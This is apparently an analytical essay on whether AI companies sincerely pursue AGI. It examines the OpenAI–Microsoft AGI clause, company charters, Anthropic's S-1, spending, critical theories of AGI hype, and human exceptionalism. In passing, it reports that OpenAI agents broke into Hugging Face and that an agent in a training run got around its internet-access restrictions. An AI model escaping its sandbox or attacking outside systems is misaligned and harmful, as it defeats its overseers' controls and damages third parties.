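Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling its technology. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and for years the partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) documents the clause's wording through the companies' announcements.

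The clause is good evidence that OpenAI's founders cared who would control AGI, because a company that used AGI only as a slogan would have had little reason to agree that achieving it would cancel its main investor's rights. But if both sides expected AGI to be decades away, neither gave up much by agreeing to the clause, so it is weak evidence that the founders expected AGI soon.

The Charter's definition was too hard to measure to help decide when the clause would apply. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given its investors. According to those documents, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Willison took this from TechCrunch's summary of the report. The companies had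 not disclosed the agreement, so the threshold comes from press reports.

The $100 billion figure makes more sense as a way of settling accounts than as a definition. Early investors' profits were capped, and $100 billion was roughly the most they could receive in total. Under this version of the clause, they would lose their rights only when OpenAI's systems could generate enough profit to pay them everything they were owed. But a dull product with a billion customers might have met the definition, and a system that could do any scientist's job would have failed it if nobody bought it. The clause also refers to an ability to generate profits, which somebody would have had to judge before the money came in.

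In October 2025, the companies changed this arrangement so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI.

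So OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it, which explains why the companies wanted a panel to decide. They didn't say what standard the panel would apply. The Decoder complained that they had published no definition, no criteria and no names of panel members. In February 2026, the companies said jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, again without saying what the definition was.

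Two months later they dropped the idea. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though no longer exclusively, and stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was dead.

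OpenAI's leaders may have given up the right to stop paying once a panel verified AGI because they doubted that this would happen soon. If they had been sure of it within a year or two, the right would have been very valuable. But they may equally have expected AGI soon and wanted to avoid years of litigation over whether it had come. They also got a cap on payments and access to Microsoft's competitors in return, and without knowing the cap, an outsider can't tell how much they thought the right was worth. The two companies had enormous sums at stake and every reason to define AGI, yet they could not find a definition they were willing to keep in a contract.

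### The Charter and the 2026 principles

Sam Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft announced the new terms. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, interpreted the principles as a turn away from AGI and towards getting AI to more people. The wording partly supports her interpretation, since the 2018 Charter uses "AGI" a dozen times and the principles, though about twice as long, use it twice. But OpenAI's mission is the same, and Altman still wants people to have "truly general AI".

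| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Ensure that AGI, which it defines, benefits all of humanity | The same mission, with no definition |
| Another project gets close to AGI first | Stop competing with it and help it, if it shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously | No such promise; OpenAI expects to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems at times |
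| Whom OpenAI serves | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | No stated duty; democratic processes should help decide key questions about AI |
| Openness | Publish most research, but probably less of it later | Release AI in stages so that society can adapt |
| Changes of policy | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change |

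The most important difference concerns OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

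The promise always left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and to work out the details case by case. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. It presents itself as the careful developer, and in September 2026 its best model outscored GPT-6 Astra on a general index that OpenAI itself published. OpenAI went on competing. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, since the promise applies only if the other project gets close before OpenAI does, and Greg Brockman thinks OpenAI is already there. But a rival can't rely on the promise, because OpenAI can always say the conditions have not been met.

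OpenAI has omitted its promise to step aside from its newer principles but hasn't withdrawn it, so Desmarais goes slightly too far in reporting that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and OpenAI doesn't say in either document which one applies where they differ. Altman commits in the newer principles to explaining how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't mention the promise to step aside, which was the most specific one OpenAI had made.

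The new language is broader in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This is only an expectation, though, and he doesn't say what would trigger such a period.

### Who could enforce a public benefit?

Anthropic's promises have more legal backing, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes. A company must file this document before it sells shares to the American public. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. The duty doesn't set how much weight each should get. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over a failure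 to balance the three, so a member of the public who lost their job to Anthropic's AI could not.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the company's board. On most other matters, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes. Public shareholders will have votes too, but they can't outvote the founders on these matters if the founders vote together. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further and concludes that public shareholders will have no voice.

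These arrangements protect the founders from investors who want more profit and less caution, but don't oblige the founders to be cautious. The trust is the main check on the founders, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that it is a strong one. He writes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust would be a much better check if its trustees could veto the release of a model and had to publish their reasons.

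The filing also warns that Anthropic cannot guarantee it will achieve its purpose. Even a sincere company would invite lawsuits if it guaranteed a benefit to humanity in a prospectus, so the warning is a poor reason for suspicion, though the L.A. Times columnist presents it as one.

### What the spending shows

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the commitments include at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, which is also a competitor. The SpaceXAI deals should eventually cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. In October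 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

Anthropic reported in the filing a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing financial notes as Anthropic's share price rose, and that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. The loss is therefore not evidence that Anthropic is using up its cash to reach AGI.

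The total amount AI companies spend on computing power is weak evidence that their executives expect AGI. Executives who privately expected AI to remain a useful office tool, and talked about AGI mainly to attract customers and investors, would still need a lot of computing power to answer customers' requests. They would probably avoid commitments that pay off only if demand keeps rising steeply, and would spend little on research with no foreseeable product. The companies have made such commitments, but expecting businesses to buy much more AI would be reason enough to make them. A breakdown of computing use between research and customers would be better evidence than the total.

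Research plans are more revealing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in the S-1 is "closing the loop", or having AI take over building better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company selling only today's products would not need such a plan. A prospectus is also more reliable evidence of a company's beliefs than its chief executive's essays, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Wehner (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, that OpenAI has filed an S-1 too, but confidentially. Automating AI research is a narrower goal than AGI, though, since a system might be excellent at it and poor at most other work.

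In 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced a similar goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. A date makes a target riskier to announce, because people can check whether it was met. But they added that they would "define what that means" when the time came, and The Decoder objected that this lets Altman choose whatever performance goal he likes. The target is fairly close to ideal for sales, because it is exciting, near and largely undefined. OpenAI would give far better evidence of intent if it said now which research tasks the system must complete and how much human help it may have.

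### Pauses and calls to slow down

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It ordered a wider pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

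A company could stage a pause as advertising, since a product that frightens its makers sounds powerful. Such a pause would probably be brief, well publicised and harmless to sales. The August pause fits this fairly well, because Astra came out about two weeks after OpenAI announced the pause. But OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell when it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is hard to explain as advertising. Neither decision is good evidence of a belief in AGI, though. Any software company whose programs broke into other people's computers would have to stop and fix them, even if its staff thought AGI was impossible.

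In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would match that. According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 that Anthropic filed about six weeks after the essay confirms that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* points out that the share sale, which could reportedly raise $100 billion, might give Anthropic enormous resources to expand faster.

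This is consistent with the essay, even though it looks hypocritical. In the original race game, a company does worst if it waits while its rival races, so a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would keep racing until the others agreed. A company that only wanted to look responsible would act the same way and say the same things, because a company that offers to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to do anything until everyone else accepts.

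Letting in outside evaluators is better evidence of whether a company means what it says, because they could find something embarrassing and the company takes that risk whether or not its rivals agree to do the same. The strength of this evidence depends largely on whether evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission.

Investors have also heard about the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School, who says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while conceding that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in the filing and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. His reading suggests that Anthropic's lawyers and bankers, at least, don't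 think fear of extinction helps sell shares.

### AGI as "deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that fear and hope both help to sell AGI. Ordinary technological hype gathers around a product and fades if the product disappoints. In what he calls deep hype, the promise is that civilisation will be transformed at some vague future date. Nobody can check that now, so attention and investment can continue for much longer. He connects this to venture capital, which funds companies that may have no profits yet but could grow enormously.

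He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern AGI: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each allows promoters to make another large claim. For example, if nobody knows what AGI would be used for, they can offer it as a cure for disease to one audience and as a strategic weapon to another.

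The argument is strongest when applied to the definition of AGI, because a company that can keep changing the description of its goal is very hard to prove wrong. OpenAI defined AGI by valuable work in its Charter and reportedly by profits in its contract. In March 2025, it described the first AGI as just one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and in August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term".

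The theory that AGI must always stay just out of reach explains the dates less well. Legg's 2028 is specific enough to check, and so is Amodei's 2024 suggestion that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Brockman's claim that OpenAI has already reached AGI doesn't fit the theory. The profits are also no longer all in the distant future. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from customers paying for systems they could already use.

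Belsunces Gonçalves based the theory on "a series of statements and documents" from leading figures, but doesn't say how he chose them. He also describes both the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes regulation, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut AI development down, as cyberlibertarians whose claims feed the hype. If optimism, pessimism, support for regulation and opposition to it all confirm the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. A fairer test would compare companies that talk a lot about AGI with similar companies that don't, and see whether the first group raises more money for the same technical results.

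### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give more weight to sincere belief. In a 2024 paper, they trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the word TESCREAL:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects machine intelligence to cause a sudden break in history
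- cosmism, which looks forward to minds merging with technology and spreading through space
- rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning and often to the dangers of AI
- effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future

Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, funding and ideas, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve the human stock. They say the promise of a splendid future helps AGI's supporters excuse harm to people alive now, and they want developers to build systems with a clear, limited purpose instead. They also object that engineers test a product under its normal operating conditions, and a machine meant to work in any environment has no such conditions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal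 of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) repeats this objection.

The claim that these ideas were present at the start is sound, at least for some of the people involved. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), in which he imagined people uploading their minds and humans spreading to the stars. Legg worked for Goertzel before co-founding DeepMind.

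The movements' presence at the start doesn't show that they direct the companies now. Cosmism isn't needed to explain why Microsoft, Amazon and ordinary shareholders have invested, and many engineers may just want interesting, well-paid work. People in the seven movements also want opposite things. Goertzel opposes regulating AGI, while some rationalists and effective altruists are among those most eager to stop it. An idea with disreputable origins can also be true. The thesis would be more persuasive if it identified decisions that company leaders made for ideological reasons and that commercial motives could not explain.

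### Four habits of persuasion

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) uses the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary to study how company leaders write about AGI. A sociotechnical imaginary is a publicly performed, institutionally supported vision of a desirable future that technology is expected to bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea mainly to compare national governments, which voters can replace. Barkett applies it to companies, whose leaders the public cannot vote out, and finds the same four rhetorical operations in Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, both from autumn 2024.

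Barkett uses the term "self-exemption" for when a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then predicts that most diseases will be defeated and the human lifespan will double. Altman's only equivalent is a brief concession that the story will not be entirely positive.

Another operation, teleological naturalisation, makes AGI look like the next stage of history instead of something companies chose to build. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and sums up decades of disputed and expensive research as "deep learning worked". Amodei suggests that humanity was already heading towards democracy and that AI can get it there sooner.

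Both writers also admit risks but quickly return to the hopeful story. Altman concedes that jobs will disappear, then observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Finally, each man describes a future that seems to need a company like his, though neither mentions competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett's quotations make all four easy to see, but the claim about qualified acknowledgment is unfair to Amodei. Barkett says the concessions carry no structural weight, but Amodei's argument about slow experiments reduces his forecast by a factor of ten or more. It is the reason he predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, instead of 1,000.

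Two essays are very weak evidence for the larger claim that competing companies come to write this way because of the position they occupy. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity, and Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so he and Altman had plenty of opportunity to learn the same habits. Barkett also chose essays that don't test the pattern hard. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is mostly about danger, would have been a harder test. The study covers only the texts, so it can't show whether they persuaded any readers.

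Barkett doesn't accuse the two men of lying. Barkett writes that the gap between Amodei's disclaimer and his predictions is "not evidence of bad faith", and calls it a sign of how strongly the position influences the person who holds it. Sincere belief and commercial interest can coexist, which answers those who treat AGI as merely a sales message. Someone who thinks AGI will cure cancer needs a great deal of computing power to build it, and investors will pay for that if they expect a return. An essay about curing cancer can then express the writer's beliefs and also help raise the money, so its role in fundraising doesn't show that the writer is insincere.

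The reply has a limit, because self-interest can also produce belief. A person whose fortune depends on AGI will probably find the arguments for it more convincing than they are, and may sincerely believe them. Cases in which belief and self-interest conflict are therefore especially useful. OpenAI's Charter would have required it to help a rival when winning was worth most, and OpenAI left that promise out of its new principles as the race grew closer.

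### Would AGI be a good goal for sincere people?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't need to settle anyone's motives. They argue that AGI is a bad guiding goal for AI research even if the people pursuing it mean every word. There are 16 of them, two of whom work at Google, and they presented the argument in 2025 at one of the main machine-learning conferences. They think AGI makes six existing problems in AI research worse:

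- People who all say "AGI" seem to agree on a goal when they don't.
- Vague goals lead to bad science, because no experiment can refute a claim about a quality that nobody has defined.
- Definitions of AGI look purely technical but contain judgements about which abilities are worth having.
- Money, fashion or luck can select a goal that has little scientific or social merit, and researchers then chase high scores on popular benchmarks.
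- Calling a tool "general" lets its makers put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed decision becomes harder later.
- The people whom AGI would affect, and experts in other fields, have little say, partly because only a few companies can afford the computing.

They recommend more specific goals, a larger number of them, and a bigger role for outsiders in choosing them.

The AGI clause is a good example of the first problem. For more than a year, OpenAI apparently had one definition of AGI for the public and another for its investors. Readers of the Charter would not have known that a contract defined the term differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the reported $100 billion threshold as a stark departure from the Charter.

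The paper has less evidence that AGI makes the other problems worse. It is a position paper and doesn't compare research aimed at AGI with other AI research. Some of its examples even count against the claim. It mentions image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, a shocking result of leaving people out, but that software had a narrow purpose and wasn't built in pursuit of AGI. Vague hypotheses and benchmark-chasing are also common in work that never mentions AGI.

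They consider the reply that researchers should keep the goal and define it better, and they credit the levels of AGI proposed at Google DeepMind with avoiding some of the confusion. They answer that a single grand goal conflicts with having many specific ones, and that "intelligence" and "generality" have become so glamorous that a careful definition can't fix the problem. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since several careful definitions existed by September 2026 and Brockman still called AGI a "spiritual concept".

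Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That is a kinder goal than outperforming people at most valuable work, but it is even less specific, and OpenAI's mission already promises to benefit all of humanity. The goal would help only if someone also specified which people should benefit, how, and who could object when they didn't.

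## What would change if humans were no longer the most intelligent beings?

If a company built AI that exceeded people at every intellectual task, humans would lose a position they have had throughout recorded history. What else they would lose is less obvious, because people often run four claims together:

- AI outperforms humans at intellectual tasks.
- AI directs events, so that what happens depends mainly on what AI systems do.
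- Humans lose any special moral importance.
- Human intelligence stops being the standard for all intelligence.

Chess programs have beaten every human player for about two decades, but they control nothing beyond the board. A far more general system could also control very little if it only answered questions and officials decided what to do with the answers. Software can control events without being intelligent. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, although any trader there understood the stock market far better than the program did.

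Ability doesn't settle moral importance either. A professor of physics outperforms a three-year-old at nearly every intellectual task, but hardly anyone thinks the professor's life matters more. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that a pig's suffering counts as much as equal suffering in a human. If he is right, being human never gave anyone's suffering extra weight, even before computers existed. Pigs' suffering would count equally even though pigs have less power and intellectual ability than humans. Power doesn't determine moral importance among humans, since a dictator may control the lives of millions of people who matter as much as he does.

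Some people say humans matter more than animals because humans are more intelligent. If they also think that more intelligence always brings more importance, they have to accept that a superintelligence would matter more than they do. They could avoid this by saying that every being above a certain level of intelligence counts equally, but then infants might fall below the level. Or they could say that what matters is the capacity to suffer, in which case an AI's intelligence would be irrelevant. A more intelligent AI may also gain more control in practice, because people have more reason to hand decisions to a system that makes them well.

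Giving up human intelligence as the standard doesn't require AI. A biologist can study how an octopus deals with the problems it faces without comparing its intelligence to a person's. Human intelligence could also remain the standard even if AI outperformed people at everything, because most definitions of AGI are based on human abilities.

### From Copernicus to Turing

Writers often put AI at the end of a list of discoveries that humbled humanity. The most famous list is from Sigmund Freud, who described three blows that science had dealt to human self-love in *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (1920). Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals. Freud thought his own theory was the most painful blow, because it showed that the conscious self "is not master in its own house". He was not the first to make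 the points about Copernicus and Darwin, according to Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud*.

Freud moved too quickly from facts to values when he wrote that, after Darwin, "Man is not different from, or better than, the animals". Common descent explains where humans came from and why they resemble apes, but someone could accept this and still think humans are better than apes.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi added a fourth revolution and credited it to Alan Turing. In *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, Floridi (2008) wrote that people are coming to see themselves as "informational organisms among many agents", and that they share a world of information with the machines they make. He doesn't think the machines are intelligent, though. In *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2014) wrote that they outperform people at more and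 more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". In his view they succeed largely because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. A warehouse robot, for example, doesn't need to recognise a shoe if someone has put a barcode on the box. This explains the robot's success better than it explains GPT-6 Astra's work on prime numbers, because people can't change the primes to suit a computer. Astra did, however, learn from a great deal of mathematics that people had written down.

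Like Floridi, Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call AI a fourth revolution, but they disagree with him about intelligence. They treat it as a capacity that both brains and machines can have, whether or not the machines are conscious. They don't claim that AI is superior across the board, and their argument is mainly about using humans as the standard for intelligence. They also argue that human dignity doesn't require humans to be the most intelligent, and suggest that it can rest on the ability to interpret oneself and respond ethically to others. But a person with advanced dementia may have lost these abilities, and a future AI might have them, so it would be safer not to make dignity depend on any ability.

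In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao compare the belief that human intelligence is central to the old belief that everything circles the Earth. They describe AI systems as other "planets" of intelligence, comparable to the human one in many ways and very different in others, and see no need to decide which planet is the centre. People can accept this and still care most about human thought, just as people who accept modern astronomy still care more about the Earth than about Neptune. Klowden and Tao also insist that AI should benefit all or most humans. They can consistently stop treating human intelligence as the standard and still put human interests first, because a view about what intelligence is doesn't determine whom AI should serve.

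Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years ago, and his Google colleague James Manyika make a similar comparison in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*. They write of "intelligence geocentrism" and suggest that general intelligence outside humans may be commonplace.

### Where the comparison fails

The history behind the comparison is shaky, because many learned people before Copernicus thought the centre was the worst place in the universe. Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, traces this view to Aristotle's physics, in which heavy matter falls towards the centre, so the Earth lies at the bottom of the universe. The medieval philosopher Maimonides wrote that things were darker and more inert the nearer they were to the centre. Dante put hell inside the Earth, with Satan frozen at its centre. Copernicus, by contrast, moved the Earth up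 among the planets and wrote that God had made the universe for our sake.

Danielson's evidence comes from philosophers, theologians and poets, so it doesn't show what most people felt, and later generations did see the change as a demotion. But it undermines the simple story in which science keeps proving humans less important. It also supports Klowden and Tao's argument, because a medieval Christian could believe both that the Earth was at the bottom of the universe and that God cared a great deal about the people on it, so position and importance were separate ideas long before AI.

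A bigger problem is that Copernicus's theory took away only a belief. A merchant who accepted it could still do everything he had done before, and had just as much say in how his town was run. AI may take away abilities and power. If a firm hands its analysis to a machine, its analysts may lose their income and, after some years without practice, their skill. AI may also compete with people for work and electricity.

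Cambria and colleagues recognise this difference and draw attention to who sets the goals, who checks the results and who gives way when a person and an AI disagree. A doctor who examines each of an AI's diagnoses and rejects the bad ones is still in charge, but one who has approved them all for ten years may no longer be able to tell which are bad. Researchers could detect this change by measuring how often people follow AI advice when they are unsure, and whether they trust it more than its accuracy warrants.

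Unlike the Earth's motion, which existed before anyone noticed it, AI exists because people build it. Klowden and Tao write that humans are "discovering (or creating)" other planets of intelligence, and the words in brackets are important because companies can choose not to build a system and governments can restrict it. Listing AI alongside Copernicus's discovery can make a business decision look like a law of nature, a habit Barkett also noticed in essays by Altman and Amodei.

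The comparison helps with the questions of standards and moral importance because it shows that people can stop treating themselves as the standard for everything and still matter morally. But it gives no reason to expect them to keep their influence.

### Chess and mathematics without human champions

Chess shows what can happen to an activity after humans stop being the best at it. Klowden and Tao point out that the game is still popular and that players use chess programs to train, test old theories and invent new kinds of competition. But people play chess for its own sake, and spectators want to see a person win. A patient usually cares more about getting the right diagnosis than about who makes it, so a hospital has less reason than a chess club to keep humans involved.

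Mathematics is somewhere between the two. An engineer may only need a theorem to be true, but mathematicians also want to know why. Programs called proof assistants can check every step of a proof written in a suitable computer language. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass such checks but give readers little insight. These proofs lack the "smell" that helps an experienced mathematician judge whether an argument is promising before checking the details.

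A perfect check can also certify the wrong statement. Fermat's last theorem concerns the equation

$$a^n+b^n=c^n$$

where n is a whole number greater than 2. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy it. If someone forgets to tell the computer that zero is excluded, it can "disprove" the theorem at once, because a = 0 and b = c = 1 is a solution for every n. The computer's logic would be faultless, and a person would still have to notice that it had answered a different question.

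Klowden and Tao reject three extreme responses to the possibility that AI will eventually match experts in every practical respect. The first is to treat mathematics as the manipulation of symbols, so that it makes no difference who does it, but this gives no guidance on which problems to study or how to inspire a student. The second is to insist that human thought has a special quality no machine can have, but people might have to keep shortening the list of things only humans can do. The third is to decide that human thinking is obsolete and leave thinking to machines, but people might then become unable to supervise or even understand them.

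A more modest change is that mathematicians would have to say what they want from mathematics. When every proof took a lot of human effort, they worked on problems that interested them and seldom had to explain why. If AI can produce correct theorems by the thousand, somebody has to decide which are worth reading. Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals and values (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). AI might become very good at predicting which theorems mathematicians would enjoy, but it would still be serving human interests rather than replacing them.

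### Philosophical posthumanism

Scholars in the humanities were questioning the use of humans as the standard long before language models existed. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), the feminist theorist Donna Haraway used the cyborg, a mixture of organism and machine, to argue that the borders between humans, animals and machines had broken down. Her political aim was for feminists to build alliances without assuming that all women share a fixed nature. She later wrote about the lives people and dogs share, and she has rejected the label "posthumanist".

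In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles asked how scientists came to think of information as separable from its physical form. She was especially critical of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined copying a person's mind into a computer. Hayles thinks human minds depend on human bodies. In later work she argued that plants and some machines also have a kind of cognition, though not consciousness. She therefore doesn't use humans as the standard for cognition, but she also doesn't expect machines to be better versions of people.

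In *The Posthuman*, Rosi Braidotti criticizes the "Man" of European humanism. She argues that this supposedly universal figure was male, white, European and healthy, and that everyone else counted as less than fully human. She wants an ethics that includes other animals and the rest of the living world.

Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025) apply related ideas to ordinary software in *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*. One of their cases is Clue, an app that predicts menstrual cycles. They find that models of this kind treat regular bodies as the norm, which doesn't fit many users' experience, and they propose designing for irregular cycles. They draw on the philosopher Karen Barad, who argues that measuring something helps to create what is measured. By this reasoning, a model's designers have already decided what will count as a normal body, so the model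 doesn't simply discover one.

Haraway, Hayles and Braidotti object to ranking beings by intelligence, partly because powerful people have so often used such rankings to justify ruling others. People who hope for superintelligence usually keep the ranking and add a place above humans. Zhu and colleagues repeat a warning by other design researchers against creating "new, undesirable centers", and a superintelligence that ruled because it was the most intelligent would surely be one. These thinkers' criticism of human exceptionalism therefore does not support the view that AI should replace humans.

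Philosophical posthumanism questions whether humans should be the standard for moral importance, but it gives little help when interests conflict. Knowing that neither humans nor machines are central doesn't settle whether a data centre should get the water that a village drinks. The idea of a universal human being has also helped many of the people it once excluded. Campaigners against slavery and for women's votes appealed to a humanity they shared with their opponents, and it would be a pity to discard that argument because others applied it unfairly.

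### Is intelligence a single scale?

There are several arguments that AI can't displace human intelligence in the sense that matters. One is that "the most intelligent being" makes no more sense than "the best vehicle". A racing car is faster than a tractor but useless for ploughing. Similarly, Astra is much better at mathematics than at routine office work, and a good office manager might have the opposite strengths. To say which is more intelligent, someone has to decide how much each ability counts, and they can't determine that by experiment.

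Comparing AI with an individual person may also be a mistake, because human intelligence is social. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger argue this in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), a reply to claims that superintelligence was imminent. For instance, building an airliner takes thousands of people, who use methods they inherited and correct each other's mistakes. An AI that surpassed every one of them might still be worse than the whole group. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika agree that intelligence is social, but they expect groups of AI agents to benefit from cooperation and the division of labour too.

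The objection to a single scale becomes weaker as AI's abilities become less uneven. Suppose a manager scores 80 for organising people and 40 for mathematics, while an AI scores 40 and 90. Which of them has the higher overall score depends on how the two abilities are weighted. If a later AI scores 90 and 95, it has the higher overall score under any weighting. Once people are no longer better at anything important, the objection can't defeat the claim that AI outperforms humans.

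The objection that intelligence has no single scale weakens the other claims less. An AI could direct events through a few abilities, such as persuading people or breaking into computers, without being more intelligent overall. Without a single scale, there is also less reason to use humans as the standard for every other mind. The lack of a scale doesn't affect moral importance, unless someone had based it on a ranking of intelligence.

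### Bodies, understanding and shared norms

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that intelligence depends on living in the world and can't be reduced to following rules or recognising patterns. A nurse who has lifted hundreds of patients knows what "heavy" means in a way that reading doesn't teach. Language models learn mostly from text, so they may have difficulty acquiring skills that depend on touch and movement. But this is a reason to doubt only some of their abilities. Proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't require physical experience, and engineers can give a machine sensors and limbs.

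In his 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, John Searle argues that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to send back, and his answers are so good that they think he speaks the language. Some critics reply that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle assumes that the answers are excellent, so his argument can't be used to show that machines will perform badly. It does challenge the view that good answers are all there is to intelligence.

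Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that greater ability would not by itself make AI accountable for what it says. Drawing partly on the philosopher Robert Brandom, he holds that accountability depends on having a place in a practice where people can challenge each other. When a doctor tells a patient that a lump is harmless, she commits herself to that claim. The patient can ask for her reasons, and she may lose trust or her licence if she was careless. A language model can produce the same sentence, but in his view people still decide whether it is correct, treat it as a diagnosis and answer for the consequences. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI a place in such a practice.

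This is a good argument against treating an AI's fluent answer as if someone had vouched for it. It also gives human practices a continuing role in deciding what counts as correct, which weighs against the claim that human intelligence is no longer the standard. But AI could still outperform people, as Fenoglio accepts, or direct events. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so without being able to make a promise or answer for breaking one. A doctor who can no longer follow the reasoning she signs off may be legally accountable but have little real control. Accountability also can't explain why humans matter morally, since babies matter and can't answer for anything.

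### Hidden human labour

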